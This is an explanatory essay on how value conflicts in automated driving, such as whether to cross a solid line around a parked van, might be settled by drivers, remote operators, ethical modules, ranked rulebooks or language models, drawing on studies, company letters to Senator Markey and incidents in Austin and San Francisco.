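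Moran expected drivers to react more slowly when the two pedestrians seemed about equally valuable, as people do in questionnaires, but the reaction times showed no such effect. The labels still influenced the drivers, who more often spared the pedestrian whom people in earlier surveys had valued more. Moran infers that drivers reacted as soon as the labels appeared and chose afterwards. In one example trial, the driver braked before choosing a side, and in another the driver first steered towards the middle of the road.

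This supports the view that a driver's first input can precede the choice, although the evidence for that order comes from example trials. It also suggests that people can consider values to some extent within about two seconds. But these drivers were watching the road and knew that an emergency was coming, and the car did not ask them to take over. A driver watching a film would have to notice a request and look up within the same 2.3 seconds.

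Some drivers may also prefer not to take over. Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, surveyed 500 students about a level 3 car that must either go over a cliff or hit a group of pedestrians. If the car was about to sacrifice the driver, 88.2% said they would take over, compared with 59.4% if it was about to sacrifice the pedestrians. Among those who agreed with the car's choice, 77.4% said they would still take over when their own life was at stake, but only 34.3% when the pedestrians' lives were.

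The survey answers describe imagined behaviour. *Moral Dilemmas in VR Driving Simulations*, Benvegnù's doctoral thesis, found that people tended to sacrifice themselves for pedestrians when they read about a dilemma, but not when they experienced it in virtual reality. Still, the survey raises a problem for handovers, because drivers may leave the decision to the car when they are in no danger, as is the case in most value conflicts.

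### The worst person to ask in an emergency

These findings support a serious objection to handing value conflicts to drivers. Someone who has stopped watching the road knows less about it than the car does, and an emergency gives them almost no time to catch up. Faulhaber and colleagues warn that giving control back under such time pressure "might quickly amount to no decision". A driver may swerve out of habit or stay in lane because they have not yet understood the scene. If the manufacturer then treats the result as the driver's moral choice, it holds the driver responsible for a judgement they never made.

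Samuel and colleagues go further and raise the possibility that automated cars should make such choices themselves. They argue that an algorithm could follow the preferences people have when they have time to think, which drivers may be unable to act on in two seconds. They concede that most drivers do not want a machine to make ethical decisions for them.

For emergencies the objection seems right. In the case of the dog on the suburban street, the car has about a second, less than half the average takeover time. But the objection depends on both the shortage of time and the need to take control, and many value conflicts involve neither. Suryana and Rahmani (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, like Rakow and colleagues, describe ethical dilemmas as a common part of everyday driving. A car can often see such a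 conflict coming, or slow down until there is time to deal with it:

| Conflict | When the car can ask | What the driver has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Saving fuel or arriving on time | Minutes ahead, when the forecast changes | How much the appointment matters |
| A fast route past a school or a slower one | Before the turn-off | How much delay is acceptable |
| A smooth ride or a quick one | Before the trip | Their own comfort |
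| Waiting behind the van or taking the side road | While slowing down, or after stopping | How much delay is acceptable |
| Crossing the solid line | While slowing down, or after stopping | The traffic rule and the state of the oncoming lane |
| Hitting the dog or swerving | Never | – |

### Answering without taking the wheel

In most of these cases, the driver can answer a question while the car keeps driving itself. They don't have to find the pedals, steady the car or change lanes, so most of the six-second buffer is unnecessary. They still have to notice the question, understand it and choose.

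How much a driver needs to know about the road depends on the question. The car could say, "Van blocking lane. Wait, or take the side road and arrive two minutes late?" This takes five to six seconds to say, and the driver can answer without looking up because the question concerns their own time. If they hesitate, the car can stop behind the van and let them answer later.

The question "May the car cross the line?" is harder to answer well. A driver who says "yes" while reading a newspaper wants to get past but has not judged whether passing is safe. The car would have to check the oncoming lane itself, and whether the driver may waive the rule at all is a legal question. If the car leaves both the safety check and the legal question to the driver, the driver needs to look at the road for about as long as they would before taking over.

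Time pressure can also impair a driver's answer to the car's question. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) examined how drivers respond to suggestions from an automated car. When drivers had too little time, they often chose to avoid a collision even when the car suggested otherwise, and so wasted time unnecessarily. The study attributes such choices to a lack of deliberation and a tendency to avoid risk or follow others. At the van, a hurried driver might likewise wait because waiting feels safe, although the side road is quicker and just as lawful. This evidence is only indirect, and no study yet seems to have directly compared drivers who answer a question about a value conflict with drivers who take the wheel to settle it.

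Some drivers also do not want to be asked. Ju and Kim cite a survey in which 94% of drivers wanted an alert in an emergency, but only 64% wanted the car to ask them to approve its decision or take over. In Ju and Kim's own results, many respondents would take the wheel even when they agreed with the car's decision, which suggests a further risk. A question about the van could prompt a startled driver to grab the wheel and pull out before checking the oncoming lane. The car can reduce this risk by first stating that it is still driving and by asking early enough that the driver has no reason to hurry.

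The driver could also answer some questions before the trip, such as how long a delay they will accept. This removes the time pressure, but the answer can go out of date. A driver who accepted a ten-minute delay before leaving may get a call on the way that makes the trip urgent, so they would need to be able to change their answer during the trip.

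## Can a remote operator settle it?

A robotaxi that has stopped behind the van has to send the question to a control room. The operator there doesn't have to find the pedals and can read a full message beside the camera images. But the operator knows nothing about the scene until the question arrives, and other vehicles may need an answer at the same time.

Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven companies replied. Their letters describe help with confusing situations in general. None describes a service for settling value conflicts, though some of the requests for help come close to such conflicts.

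### From request to answer

In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the remote specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. In its letter, Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents do not watch a vehicle until it sends a request.

At Waymo, the ADS sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. Software matches the request with a free agent who is certified for that type of question. The agent reviews the request and answers, on average within "a matter of seconds". Meanwhile the ADS keeps control of the car, and it resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. If advice arrives, the ADS checks it against the current scene and may follow,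 delay or reject it. The agent then returns to a pool to await a request from another vehicle.

In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request. The agent can approve it or suggest another, such as making two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area instead of waiting for it to clear. This is close to the choice at the van. At May Mobility, agents approve or suggest driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". This resembles a scope of autonomy in which the vehicle sends a request whenever it reaches the limit of what it may do alone. May Mobility does not list the pre-approved behaviour, so outsiders cannot tell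 whether it includes crossing a solid line.

Unusual static obstacles, such as a parked van, accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These shares do not show how far the number of requests fell, or whether the cars now make some trade-offs that agents used to approve.

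### Who may move the car

Five of the companies rule out remote driving. Waymo does too, but it has built a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Tesla's operators have more power. They can change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla intends remote driving to get a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of Tesla's crash filings classifies an incident as a remote operator collision.

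At 10 mph, a Tesla operator could drive the 30 metres past the van in about 7 seconds. The operator would make the decision and carry it out, and would need up-to-date images throughout. An agent at one of the other companies could only give permission, leaving the manoeuvre to the ADS.

### Agents, delays and missing figures

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

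The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares these delays with the figures it obtained from the other companies:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

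Markey's office considers this range a serious risk. It cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

Network delay matters little for the van. Cutting it from 250 to 150 milliseconds each way would give the operator only 0.2 seconds more to decide. Reading the request takes much longer than sending it, and waiting for a free operator may too.

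All seven companies declined to disclose how often operators intervene. Waymo reports only that requests per mile have fallen over time, and considers their raw number immaterial to how well the ADS performs. The rate is hard to infer from its staffing figures. Its vehicles drive four million miles a week with 70 agents on duty, so each agent covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. An agent could be handling 34 short requests an hour, or one every ten miles, but could also be handling only three or four. Without knowing how many requests there are and what they concern, nobody outside the companies can tell how often operators already settle value conflicts.

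Markey's office also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. Knowing the rules may not be enough to settle a value conflict. Whether drivers expect others to cross a solid line around a delivery van depends partly on a city's customs, which an agent in another American state might not know either.

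### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, hinged signs that tell other traffic to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in an adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car before an agent in Novi,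 Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

The NTSB released this preliminary account in March 2026 and has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

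The incident happened after Waymo had tried to fix a related fault. The American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a school bus could drive on before the bus switched off its lights or withdrew its stop arm. Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the update.

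Waymo maintains that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras.

The agent in Michigan made an error of fact. The signals were active, so Texas law required the car to stay where it was, and there was no trade-off to settle. A value conflict could arise if a bus broke down with its stop arms stuck out and no pupils nearby. Someone would then have to decide whether traffic should wait for a mechanic. An agent with a perfect view could still judge that badly, and the Austin case doesn't show how well agents make such judgements. But any decision about values also depends on facts, and an agent who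 wrongly answers "No" could get the decision wrong before considering the values.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so the agent's "no" could have applied to either one. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and concluded that passing was allowed.

### Why did the car's own perception not prevail?

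The Waymo car stopped before any other vehicle did, so its software had presumably detected something that looked like a school bus with active signals. All seven companies say their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice, so Markey's office asks why this car did, and whether the agent held an American licence or received outdated images. The agent's location rules out overseas staffing as the cause. Outdated images seem unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove on. The NTSB has not explained why the ADS accepted the agent's answer.

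One plausible explanation is that the car checks advice mainly for collision risks. Motional's example of a reason to refuse advice is an object in the planned path, and Waymo's is a cyclist. If the lane beside the bus was clear, a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The same check might allow the car to cross a solid line whenever the oncoming lane is empty, whether or not anyone has the authority to permit it.

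Another possible explanation is that the software gave the agent's answer more weight than its own perception. Suppose the software is 90% certain that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the signals are active at

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

The agent's "No" has overturned the car's fairly confident perception, but a probability of 8% is still too high for driving past children. If passing wrongly is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the probability is below about 1%. It should therefore stay stopped and ask a second agent. A second "No" would lower the probability to about 0.1%, but only if the two agents' errors are independent. If both misread the same unclear image, the second answer adds little information. The car could also wait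 for the school bus to leave, which usually happens soon.

The car's own software may not have been reliable either. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus in September 2025, then drove around it, past the stop arm and pupils getting off. The regulator's summary does not mention a remote agent. Letting the car's perception overrule the agent would therefore help only if the perception is good enough. A safer rule would be for the car to stay stopped whenever either it or the agent detects active signals.

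### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases they also sent a request to confirm that they could proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

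According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., at first without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

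Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders had to move a car in two cases.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the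 stopped cars from those of the power cut.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which may have cut some cars off from their agents. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that the cars may have rejected all the advice they received, or that Waymo had no good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its agents could handle. Waymo's filing confirms that there were too many requests but does not establish whether poor sorting made the delays worse.

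### How a queue forms

Suppose ten agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds. If 40 cars send requests at once, the first ten get an answer after 30 seconds and the last ten after two minutes. That wait is long enough for California to count the last ten as "stoppage events".

Usually requests arrive at random times. The ten agents can handle 20 requests a minute, but waits become long well before that limit. The table uses a standard queueing model, the Erlang C formula, which assumes that handling times vary around the 30-second average:

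| Requests per minute | Share of agents' time in use | Average wait for a free agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 0.8 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 50 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | Grows by 30 seconds every minute |

At 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 12 a minute, the agents need another 12.5 minutes to clear the queue. This may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo suspended its service.

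A value conflict takes longer to handle than a yes-or-no question. The car at the van, for instance, allows the operator a minute. If two of the 12 requests a minute take a full minute each, the agents are busy 70% of the time instead of 60%, which does little harm. But if all 12 take a full minute, the agents can handle only ten a minute, and the queue keeps growing.

Many requests can arrive at once because they often have a common cause. One power cut led hundreds of cars to send the same request, and a flood or a parade could leave just as many with no way forward except across a solid line. A company that staffs for the average number of requests would have too few agents during such a surge. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager told supervisors that the company can increase remote assistance to match demand. According to KQED, another Waymo manager could not say how many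 extra staff the company had hired for surges.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent may have to free one car before the next can move. If requests are handled strictly in order of arrival, an agent could answer one from a car that is still stuck behind another. A car stopped in front of an ambulance could also have to wait while an agent helps one parked safely at the kerb.

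Cars could shorten the queue for remote operators if they received its current length. The slower the reply, the less it is worth waiting for, so during a surge in requests a car with a lawful detour should take it early. This also frees an operator to help a car that has no such detour.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A company could do the same with value conflicts, such as by letting every car on a flooded street cross the solid line. This would be efficient, but a supervisor would then decide for a whole fleet, which handing over individual cases was meant to avoid.

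### How well do operators judge?

There is little public evidence on operators' awareness, speed and workload, and almost none of it concerns value conflicts. The 2025 experiments with roadworks and a touch screen tested ways of telling a car where to go, not how operators weigh a traffic rule against a passenger's appointment. The 2019 finding on delay concerns remote driving, which most of the companies do not use.

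The companies' letters describe operators' working conditions, but none reports how often operators make mistakes, or how their answers change late in a shift or when requests pile up. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's operators usually spend seven and a half hours in their seats. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

What operators can see also varies by company. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car's sensors detect and can check what it intends to do. Motional's agents can see only what is outside the car and have no access to cabin cameras or microphones. At the van, they could judge the queue behind but would not know that the passenger was late unless the car included this in its message.

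The way a company assesses its agents may also influence their answers. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and agents who make a mistake immediately lose their certificate until they have had further training. This makes sense for questions that have a correct answer, such as those about school-bus signals, but in a value conflict it could push agents towards the answer that is easiest to defend. An agent who tells the car to wait behind the van has broken no rule, however long the queue becomes, while one who permits the crossing risks blame if anything goes wrong. The target for handling time would also discourage agents from taking longer to study the scene.

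### Is the advice really optional?

The companies argue that remote assistance is a convenience and that their vehicles remain safe without it. Interiano writes that if a specialist does not respond, an Aurora truck should still be able to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox considers network delay less critical than in remote driving, because the ADS would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is on the road. Waymo adds that the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo also reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. That record is impressive, but the cars had remote assistance, so it cannot show how safe they would be without it.

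Markey's office answers that a vehicle that must stop when it loses contact with its operators evidently relies on them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation. Smith similarly considers a car arguably level 3 rather than level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver would not.

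Waymo's own filing supports the critics in part. In it, Waymo says that cars unsure about a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed", which hardly fits its description of the advice as optional. Waymo also notes that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the assistance to proceed. Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "safe". A stationary car at an intersection is unlikely to hit anyone, so it does not need advice to avoid a collision, but it may need advice to get out of an ambulance's way.

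In a value conflict, the car must be able to reject an operator's permission but not an operator's refusal. If the operator permits it to cross the solid line and a lorry appears, the car must be able to refuse to cross. But if the operator refuses permission, the car must not cross just because it calculates that crossing is better, or the operator would have no authority. Permission should also be explicit, so the car should not treat an operator's "No" to a question about a bus's signals as permission to cross.

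## Can an ethical module or a rule set in advance decide instead?

An ethical module on board the car needs no network connection and serves only that car, so conflicts don't wait in a queue. Designers could send it the conflicts that a driver or remote operator would answer too late. They could also settle conflicts before the trip, with a ranking of rules or a setting chosen by the passenger. Either way, people still make the value judgement, but in advance and for situations they have only imagined.

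### Beside the planner or in front of it

The planner is the software that works out what the car could do next. One type of ethical module checks every action the planner proposes and can block it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced this idea as an "ethical governor", which *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes as evaluating a plan before the machine carries it out. Another type runs alongside the planner and makes recommendations that the planner does not have to follow.

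*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes an adviser called RoTRA. The car sends it a context (standard or emergency), its beliefs about the road and its intentions. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions match and returns the actions those rules call for, labelled "must" if the law requires them and "should" if they are only recommended. For example, when visibility is seriously reduced, headlights must be on and fog lights should be on. Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 for the program because some had to be split.

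When RoTRA's recommendations conflict, as "must not cross the line" and "should not hold up traffic" do at the van, it leaves the final decision to the car. One reason is that following rules to the letter can look strange. For example, the Highway Code lets a driver switch off the headlights at night on a lit street, but doing so would alarm other road users.

A gate gives a firmer guarantee than an adviser, because an action it rejects never reaches the steering or the brakes. But it can only choose among the plans it receives. If the planner proposes two ways of passing the van and never proposes waiting, the gate has to allow one of them or block both. An adviser can add an option the planner left out, but it cannot make the planner use it.

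A module can also combine the two roles. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that handles some ethical choices with its own software and delegates other, specified situations to a separate module. That module acts as a gate for those situations only. This is close to what Rakow and colleagues mean when they name an ethical module as a possible recipient of a value conflict.

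### Does the module take over the decision?

If one company writes both the planner and the ethical module, passing a conflict from the planner to the module leaves the decision with that company. The separation may still be useful, because an inspector can check the module's ranking without reading the rest of the code.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) argues that machines cannot make ethical decisions because they process symbols without understanding them. Its example is a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet people would rightly object to its behaviour. Designers therefore have to constrain what such a machine does, without pretending that it deliberates. One can accept this practical point while doubting the paper's view of machine understanding.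 *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) also makes the point, noting that a car's choice in a crash follows from logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier.

Authority does shift if someone other than the designer writes the rules. If the road authority maintains the module's rule on solid lines and the manufacturer cannot change it, the module's decision at the van is partly the road authority's. Narayanan's fuzzy reasoner, by contrast, used parameters that Narayanan had chosen, so its decisions were still the designer's.

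### Choosing the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, designed an agent for situations in which every available plan violates some principle. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the system assumes its normal operation is ethical, because developers have already tested or verified it. In exceptional circumstances, a planner proposes new plans and lists the principles each would violate. The agent then chooses a plan using an ethical policy that ranks the principles by how bad it is to violate them.

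Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow the opposite of φ. A policy is a finite set of such principles, all ranked against one another, with ties allowed. The agent favours the plan that violates the fewest and least serious principles, and always ranks a plan that violates none first.

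Dennis and colleagues' test case is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's ranking of harms puts harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The possible landing sites are an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. With at least one site available, there are 15 possible combinations. The researchers used model checking, in which a program works through every possible run of the agent, and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it cannot reach the empty field. The ranking treats the road and the field with power lines as equally bad, since both put only property at risk.

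The proof shows that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and otherwise picks the least unethical. This guarantee is limited to what the agent knows, so an agent that wrongly believed a school bus had switched off its signals could drive past the children and still satisfy it.

A proof that the agent follows its ranking also does not show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher give an example in which relying on the people affected to approve the ranking would probably have failed. They programmed a simulated smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits harm as a side effect of a good action but not as the means to it. Having the lights on counted as −1, because it uses energy, and people being safe counted as +10. When a fire broke out in the dark, people needed the lights on to get out.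 The software ruled out the evacuation because the lights were a slightly bad means to a very good end.

The same reasoning could leave the car stuck at the van. If designers gave crossing the solid line a value of −1, the car could not cross it even to let an ambulance through, because crossing would be the means of clearing the way. The smart home's developers could not agree on a remedy at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the energy use as a later effect of the lights rather than a step towards the evacuation. Because somebody approving a list of plausible values might miss this problem, Dennis and Fisher also recommend testing specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire. *Formal Raising* (2026) extends ethical verification to the whole development of an AI system and adds configurable priorities that resolve conflicts and come with explanations.

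### Weighing stakeholders' arguments

Liao and colleagues propose a module called Jiminy that collects norms from stakeholders such as regulators, manufacturers and users. Because they cannot be on call for every machine, each has an "avatar", a set of rules that identify ethically sensitive situations and specify what the machine should do in them. If no avatar flags a situation, the planner proceeds as usual.

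The module turns the norms into arguments, each a recommendation with its reasons. Some arguments defeat others. The module accepts an argument if nothing defeats it, or if the module has rejected every argument that defeats it. So if A defeats B, B defeats C, and nothing defeats A, the module accepts A and C.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also describes three methods that Jiminy tries in turn when accepted arguments lead to incompatible recommendations. Jiminy first examines how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another. It then merges their norms, so that one stakeholder's knowledge can complete another's reasoning. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in the circumstances only if both of these methods fail.

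Suppose a road authority, a manufacturer and a passengers' association have written norms for the blocked lane. The association argues that the car should pass the van because the passenger will otherwise be late. The authority argues that the car should not cross the line because it is solid. The two arguments defeat each other, so the module has a dilemma in which it could accept either one.

If there is a side road, the first method produces a decision. The manufacturer's norms provide the argument that the detour makes the passenger two minutes late, which is within the five minutes the passenger accepts. This argument defeats the association's, and no other argument defeats it. The association's argument was the only one against the authority's, so the authority's argument stands and the car takes the side road.

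If there is no side road, the module merges the stakeholders' norms. Suppose the authority lets cars cross a solid line to pass a "stationary obstruction" but does not define the term, while the manufacturer's norms count a van with its hazard lights on and its rear door open as one. Neither set of norms permits the crossing alone, but together they do, because the manufacturer's definition triggers the authority's exception, perhaps in a case the authority never meant to include. Liao and colleagues suggest that, in sensitive applications, stakeholders might agree to stop at the earliest stage that resolves the dilemma, partly to avoid such combinations.

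If the authority allows no exception, the module has to use its last method. A rule might rank the road authority above the passenger in ordinary traffic, in which case the car would wait.

Each stage greatly increases the number of combinations of arguments to consider. Ten arguments can form about a thousand sets and 30 can form about a billion, although a good program need not examine them all. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues propose an "anytime" version that starts with the simplest stage and improves its recommendation until a deadline. At the van, the deadline could be the last moment when a handover is feasible. Two cars with the same norms but different processors might then treat the same van differently. The main worked example in *The Jiminy Advisor* is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a danger to society, so it does not show how the method performs on the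 road.

### Sharing out risk

Another kind of module compares how much danger each path creates. Goodall gives a basic formula for this:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

The sum covers the possible outcomes x of a path X. P(x|X) is the probability of outcome x if the car takes path X, and s(x) is the severity of that outcome. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

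The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Planners that distribute risk take that into account as well, and Suryana and colleagues cite work by Geisslinger and colleagues that builds ethical principles into planning under risk. Suppose the car may pass the van, but a cyclist is riding the other way and the van's driver might step out. The expected harm, in invented units, could be:

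| Path | Van driver | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the van | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Midway | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A planner that minimises total harm drives close to the van. One that minimises the greatest risk to any individual drives midway between the van and the cyclist, which slightly increases total harm but avoids placing most of it on the van's driver. Letting the cyclist go by first nearly removes one of the risks, but then the planner has to compare danger with delay.

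Evans and colleagues propose a related approach, Ethical Valence Theory, in which each road user has a claim to safety. When the car cannot satisfy every claim, it weighs them by features that experts have chosen in advance as ethically relevant, such as whether somebody is a child or the car's own passenger. Changing the decision rule lets the theory accommodate different moral positions. But Evans and colleagues hold that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, so it has nothing to weigh. In the example of the van and the empty oncoming lane, the conflict is between a rule and a deadline, so a module that weighs only claims to safety would be of little help.

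### Language models as judges

A language model can respond to a description of almost any scene, including one its developers did not foresee. Researchers have tested such models mostly on life-and-death dilemmas, often from the Moral Machine. This online survey gathered 40 million decisions about automated cars from people in 233 countries and territories.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether larger models come closer to these human preferences. It compares the models with the spread of human answers, without marking any answer as correct. This is reasonable for a survey in which people disagreed, but a model that matched the survey perfectly would reproduce the disagreement, and a car can take only one path. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) poses dilemmas between protecting passengers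 and minimising casualties. Some versions cast the model as a passenger, and some put family members or co-workers in the car, which can show whether the model's answer depends on who is inside.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 3,780 responses to trolley problems from several companies' language models with more than 100 million human votes. Prompts that told the models to reason explicitly often made their answers more decisive but also more divergent. The dilemmas were not specific to driving, but if a prompt's wording can change a moral verdict, a manufacturer could change how its cars treat people by editing a sentence, perhaps without realizing it.

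*DriveCombo* (2026) is closer to the blocked-lane case. It turns written traffic rules into simulated driving scenes and tests models on several rules at once, at five levels of difficulty. A model that does well might correctly combine the ban on crossing a solid line with the duty to obey a police officer, but that would not settle whether an appointment justifies breaking the ban. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on Chinese philosophy, and choosing a tradition is itself a choice between values.

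Language models also lack the 2016 agent's main advantage, formal verifiability. Dennis and Fisher note that current methods may not be able to formally verify systems that learn their ethics purely from data, so developers have to rely on testing.

### Settling the conflict before the trip

If people have to make the value judgement in advance anyway, a separate module may be unnecessary. The designers could put the answer directly into the planner as a ranked rulebook. For the blocked lane, it might read:

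1. Avoid collisions.
2. Obey police officers.
3. Do not cross solid lines.
4. Do not make the passenger more than five minutes late.
5. Do not hold up other traffic.

The car compares two plans at the highest rule on which they differ. Waiting breaks rules 4 and 5, but crossing breaks the higher-ranked rule 3, so the car waits. If it can take the side road and arrive two minutes late, it does so, because that breaks no rule. The ranking is easy to read, and the car doesn't have to hand the decision to anyone.

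A strict ranking is also rigid, because no delay, whether six minutes or six hours, can justify crossing the line. The designers could add a rule above the third, such as "do not block a road for more than ten minutes". But they would have to defend the ten-minute limit and decide whether it should be shorter when an ambulance is waiting.

The "ethical knob" is a setting that gives the passenger part of the choice. In its original form, it lets the passenger set how far the car should favour its occupants over other people in a crash. An everyday version might let the passenger choose between a fast trip and a considerate one. Like a delay limit agreed before the trip, this lets a person decide without time pressure.

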